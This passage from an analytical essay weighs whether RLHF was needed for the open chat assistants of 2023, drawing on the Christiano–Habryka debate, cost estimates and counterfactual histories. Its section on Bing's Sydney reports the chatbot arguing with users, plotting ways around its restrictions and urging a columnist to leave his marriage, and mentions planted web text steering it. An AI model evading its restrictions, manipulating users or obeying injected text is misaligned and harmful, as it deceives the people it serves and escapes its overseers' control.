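| Zephyr | yes | some | yes | possibly | ChatGPT |
| R1's students | partly | not published | some | probably | ChatGPT |
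| Olmo 3 | yes | yes | yes | probably | ChatGPT |
| talkie, first stage only | no | no | no | no | modern assistants |

Self-Instruct, Dolly 2.0 and the first stage of talkie borrowed only the example. All three were weak assistants, but they also had weak or unusual base models. LIMA and Dromedary borrowed little more, started from the largest LLaMA, and did far better. Quality in the table follows the base model more closely than the number of borrowings. Among models of the same size, ChatGPT's data still gave an advantage. Vicuna was slightly ahead of Guanaco and 9 points ahead of Humpback.

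No system escapes the last column. Everyone who built one of these assistants knew that OpenAI had already built one.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT's success

People were arguing about the importance of RLHF before any of the open models of 2023 existed. Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, seven weeks before Alpaca (Christiano, 2023). Some people in AI safety blamed RLHF for hastening dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation learning (supervised training on demonstrations) worked nearly as well, and that cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought it would become increasingly certain that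 others would have developed it anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that to RLHF. He also argued that nobody else had been about to do the same, because a year and a half had passed between the releases of the two models. It was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

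Christiano answered that the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, where OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning, was modest. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decision to train ChatGPT for conversation and make it easy for anyone to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a "very similar" effect, and that GPT-4 would probably have made the public notice if ChatGPT hadn't.

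Habryka saw this as the likely crux. He thought good supervised data would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over the model, particularly over controversial statements, which he considered the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano disagreed, writing that demonstrations give developers finer control and that earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

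Each of them relied on a comparison in which several things changed at once. ChatGPT had both RLHF and a newer base model than GPT-3, and in the grades that Wang and colleagues collected, most of the improvement in OpenAI's models came before reinforcement learning. Christiano's example of supervised training, text-davinci-002, had learned partly from highly rated model answers, so it shows how well a model can do without reinforcement learning but is weak evidence about training on dialogues alone. OpenAI's contractors also preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version 73% of the time, which is a wider gap than "nearly as well" suggests. But the contractors saw the two models' answers together, while someone trying a chatbot for the first time in 2022 would have had nothing as good to compare it with.

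Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing about investment. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion 2–5% of the total, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Neither estimated the effect on open assistants.

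Christiano had first objected that $10 billion for one product left too little credit for everything else, such as the existence of OpenAI or the decisions of Google's managers. Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole company. Alpaca similarly needed both a base model and a supply of answers. If only RLHF could have produced good enough answers, then Meta and the inventors of RLHF would each have been fully responsible for Alpaca. But LIMA and Guanaco got good answers mostly or entirely from people, so there were other sources of answers. LLaMA was much harder to replace in early 2023.

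### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. It argued with users, plotted ways around its restrictions and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, as Engadget recalls in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Habryka returned to the thread under Christiano's post and offered this as new evidence. If the pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed correctly, Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference in whether a company could sell the product.

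Gwern based this guess on Sydney's tendency to repeat itself, as base models do, and on how little time Microsoft seemed to have had to build its own RLHF system. Gwern also guessed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that, but it doesn't settle how the company trained Sydney.

One commenter accepted the guess that Sydney had no RLHF, but concluded that Microsoft must have done its supervised training badly. The commenter argued that text-davinci-002 and the early-2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA had no RLHF either, and they didn't repeat themselves like this. Another commenter pointed out that Bing's built-in web search let users plant text online for Sydney to find and act on. ChatGPT had no web search at the time, so the two products faced different attacks.

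According to Engadget, The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. The report makes it more likely that Sydney's training was unfinished, but it doesn't show that RLHF was the missing part. Better supervised data might have helped too. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations.

Another commenter suggested a weaker version of Habryka's argument, which is more persuasive. On this view, RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does more to prevent bad ones, and companies decide whether to launch a product largely by its bad answers. The evidence from the open models is mixed, since LIMA's refusals were unreliable but Dromedary learned to refuse from a few written rules.

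Even so, the argument applies mainly to large companies with a reputation to protect. People who download a model to experiment with will put up with behavior that would embarrass Microsoft. Thousands of people copied Alpaca's code even though Stanford considered the model's safety measures inadequate.

### What ChatGPT's builders said later

Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, gave an account that partly supports Christiano. He told MIT Technology Review in March 2023, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, that OpenAI had started from the same language model as InstructGPT, used a similar method, and added some conversational data, which had "a big positive impact". But OpenAI combined this data with RLHF, so we can't tell from his account what the conversational data would have achieved alone.

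John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley. In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether outsiders could have reproduced ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. According to TwinMind's automatic summary of the interview, Schulman answered that they could have come close if OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 available for fine-tuning. He said they would have needed several rounds of training in which people edited the model's answers, rather than a single round on purely human-written ones.

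An answer that a person writes from scratch may depend on knowledge or reasoning the model lacks, so the model can't learn to match it exactly. An edited version of the model's own answer is closer to what it can already produce. Training on edited answers uses no reinforcement learning, and it doesn't strictly need preference data because people correct the answers without ranking them. But it needs paid editors and a new version of the model for each round.

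Schulman was also talking about matching ChatGPT, which is harder than building an open assistant that people find useful. LIMA achieved the easier goal with one round of training on human-written answers.

A small amount of data can also fix faults that look serious. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman recalls that early versions of ChatGPT claimed they could send emails or call an Uber. OpenAI added roughly 30 examples in which the model said it couldn't do such things, and it then responded sensibly about other abilities that the examples hadn't mentioned. This is the kind of simple fix that Christiano had in mind, although OpenAI mixed the examples with all its other training data.

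The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) reached the opposite conclusion a month after Alpaca, arguing that a model like ChatGPT requires reinforcement learning. He had wondered why imitating human answers wasn't enough. A talk by Schulman convinced him that demonstrations can teach a model to invent answers, an argument Gudibande and colleagues also made. A reward model can give invented answers low scores, so that the assistant learns to admit when it doesn't know.

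This is a good reason to expect supervised assistants to be less truthful. But it depends on human and model scorers recognizing invented answers, which crowd workers often failed to do. It also doesn't show that anyone would have rejected a supervised assistant for inventing things. Alpaca stated falsehoods more often than its teacher, and many people still used it.

### Copying an assistant and making the first one

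Alpaca's $600 and Vicuna's $300 are the marginal costs of building another assistant when a good one already exists. Without RLHF, builders would have had no RLHF model to copy, so the relevant figure is the total cost of the first assistant, including everything later builders get for free.

OpenAI hasn't published what it paid for InstructGPT's human data. If each of the 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings took ten minutes, the work took about 7,700 hours and cost $115,000–190,000 at the freelance rate of $15–25 an hour. The true cost may be higher, since a contractor might have had to read nine answers for one ranking. This estimate also excludes five years of research salaries.

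At the same wages, 10,000 long human-written answers would have cost $100,000–167,000. A developer that didn't know about RLHF could therefore have bought a large set of good demonstrations for about what OpenAI spent on human data. It might have got less for its money than OpenAI did, since *AlpacaFarm* found that comparisons improved a supervised model when more demonstrations did not.

Only one developer needs to pay for the demonstrations if it publishes them, as Databricks and OpenAssistant did. Others can then train on them and pay only for computing, as Guanaco's developers did. So later assistants could have become very cheap without RLHF too, and OpenAI's ban on competing models wouldn't have applied to them.

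Pretraining, the largest expense, would have cost the same with or without RLHF. At ordinary prices, pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would have cost around $700,000, which was too much for a university group that could afford Alpaca. Open assistants were not possible until someone with enough money released a strong base model.

### What ChatGPT supplied besides data

ChatGPT created demand for chat assistants. In a comment on Christiano's post, Habryka quoted a report that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. OpenAssistant's thousands of volunteers probably would not have written training data for free for a kind of product they had never tried.

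It also showed builders what kind of answers to aim for. In the URIAL experiments, example answers in ChatGPT's style worked much better than plainer ones, at least as judged by OpenAI's own models. A clear target had also helped OpenAI's staff. According to TwinMind's summary, Schulman says the people who wrote and rated data for InstructGPT had only a vague task, to complete text in a nice or helpful way. With chat, he says, they could picture a helpful robot and knew what it should do.

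*John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018* quotes Schulman's later, stronger claim that, "with full hindsight", a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If that is even roughly true, knowing what to build would have saved years. The idea of a chat assistant didn't come from RLHF, however. Google had trained LaMDA for dialogue without RLHF before ChatGPT existed.

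Users' prompts mattered less than the demand or the target, because contractors or a base model could write serviceable ones.

All these benefits came from ChatGPT's popularity, so they depended on RLHF only if a supervised chatbot would have been much less popular. The commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about this. One thought that some combination of imitation and clever prompting would have excited journalists and investors just as much, because the attraction was a free and convenient chat interface. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, and noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that the new model was much better at dialogue. But OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 as a chat assistant, so the improvement could have come from RLHF, from the conversational data that Fedus described, or from both.

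### If OpenAI had sold only supervised assistants

If OpenAI had stopped at text-davinci-002 and then made a chatbot by training a similar model on conversations, Self-Instruct and LIMA would have needed no changes. Alpaca's builders would have had a slightly worse teacher model at a similar price. Honovich and colleagues paid about two cents per example generated by text-davinci-002, so 52,000 examples would have cost roughly $1,000.

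When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on text-davinci-003's answers, 54% of the resulting model's responses got the top grade. Training on text-davinci-002's answers would have given about 52%, assuming it closed the same fraction of the gap between GPT-3 and its teacher, which was smaller for text-davinci-002. This rough estimate ignores tone and refusals, and assumes both teachers' answers were equally easy to imitate. Still, a loss of two or three points wouldn't have stopped anyone from releasing the model.

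Open assistants would also have arrived at nearly the same time without RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had been available for much of 2022, but Alpaca came out within weeks of LLaMA, which suggests that its builders had been waiting for a base model.

It is less certain that Vicuna would have appeared without RLHF, because its training data came from people who liked ChatGPT enough to publish their conversations. A chatbot trained only with supervised learning would have had to become popular first. If it had, models trained on its conversations would probably have learned its helpful manner as readily as Vicuna learned ChatGPT's, but they would have had fewer and less reliable refusals to learn from.

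If OpenAI had collected no human ratings, its assistant would have resembled the first InstructGPT beta of 2021, which learned only from demonstrations. This case is harder to judge because nobody has published a comparison of models trained on such an assistant's outputs. Developers of open assistants would have had more reason to train directly on human answers, as LIMA did.

### If no company had offered a strong assistant

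In this case Alpaca, Vicuna, Zephyr and ShareGPT would not exist. Builders would have base models, the web, and whatever they wrote or paid for. They could still use the methods of Self-Instruct and Dromedary for little more than the cost of computing, or start from a few thousand human-written examples, as Humpback did. Following LIMA's approach with a thousand long answers would cost at most $10,000–17,000.

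The results could have been respectable, since both LIMA and Humpback did better than text-davinci-003 in comparisons. But those comparisons overstate how well developers would have done in a world without strong assistants, because both models' builders knew what a good answer from ChatGPT looked like. The plain version of URIAL suggests how much worse the first attempts in that world might have been.

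Dolly and OpenAssistant probably wouldn't have happened in the same form, since both were responses to ChatGPT. But research groups also had their own reasons to do this kind of work. *Self-Instruct* and *Unnatural Instructions* both appeared in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the researchers must have started before it. Meta gathered LLaMA's Wikipedia text in the summer of 2022, so it was preparing the model before ChatGPT showed how popular an assistant could be. Google had already published FLAN in 2021, a model tuned on instructions for conventional tasks without the use of human preferences.

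Researchers were already teaching models to follow instructions, but mostly with benchmark tasks in mind. FLAN's data later made a poor chatbot, which suggests that a focus on ordinary people's requests would have been missing. Self-Instruct moved away from benchmark tasks, but its builders already had InstructGPT as an example. Without InstructGPT, somebody would have had to decide to train for ordinary requests. The idea is simple, and LaMDA's developers had come close to it, but no experiment can determine how long it would have taken to catch on. Of the three histories, this one has the longest plausible delay. Even here, the delay would come from the lack of an example and of demand, because the training methods were available and cheap.

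### If RLHF had come a year or two later

If OpenAI had presented InstructGPT in January 2024 instead of January 2022, the open assistants of spring 2023 would have been trained on answers from supervised teacher models or from people, with the costs and quality described above. They would have preceded the first RLHF model by most of a year.

RLHF's benefits would then have spread quickly. Once one company offered a better teacher, builders could have collected its answers and fine-tuned their models again for a few hundred dollars, as Alpaca did. Until then, their models would have given somewhat worse answers for about a year. PPO's 11-point gain in *AlpacaFarm* is a fair measure of that loss for a small model, though part of the gain came from longer answers.

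Developers who started later might also have had an easier time. Christiano mentioned that a developer with a strong enough model might use its predictions of what people would prefer instead of collecting new human data. GPT-4's labels later gave some of the benefit of human labels, and Dromedary could recognize harmless answers without RLHF.

Not having RLHF would have hurt the assistants of 2024 and 2025 more than those of 2023. Llama 2-Chat relied on RLHF, and both DPO and DeepSeek's GRPO were developed from it. Developers could have arrived at reinforcement learning on checkable answers without first using human feedback, since PPO wasn't invented for language models, but they would have had less practice with reinforcement learning.

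### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

RLHF could have been essential to open assistants without the safety researchers who developed it being essential. Let S be the extra time that builders would have needed to make a useful assistant without RLHF, and R the time until somebody outside AI safety developed RLHF. Without the safety researchers, open assistants would have come later by about

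min(S, R)

because builders would have used whichever became available first. If S is three months and R is two years, the delay is three months. If S is five years and R is one, it is one year. Safety research can have caused a large change in timing only if both numbers are large. Christiano thought that both were small, and Habryka that both were substantial. The experiments with open models bear almost entirely on S.

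Christiano's history gives some reason to think that R was not tiny. Before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. An early attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to move on to more ambitious alignment methods, started a larger team in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. People with ordinary commercial motives had little reason to persist, because language models weren't yet useful enough to sell.

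Christiano argued that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have chosen not to work on it if someone had convinced him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

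Habryka asked for better evidence, such as RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano's. Few existed by 2022. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but Irving, who had moved there, was one of the researchers. The lack of independent teams doesn't show that nobody else would have formed one, because once OpenAI had published its method, other companies could adopt it instead of inventing it.

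Christiano thought that if people had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Such methods include FeedME and the repeated editing that Schulman described. A company that sells a language model soon learns which answers its customers dislike, and an obvious response is to pay people to pick out or correct the bad ones.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He had an obvious interest in a low figure. He also thought critics of safety-minded researchers would have a better case if they objected to those researchers helping to train language models at all, rather than to RLHF. That objection would hold even if RLHF had made no difference.
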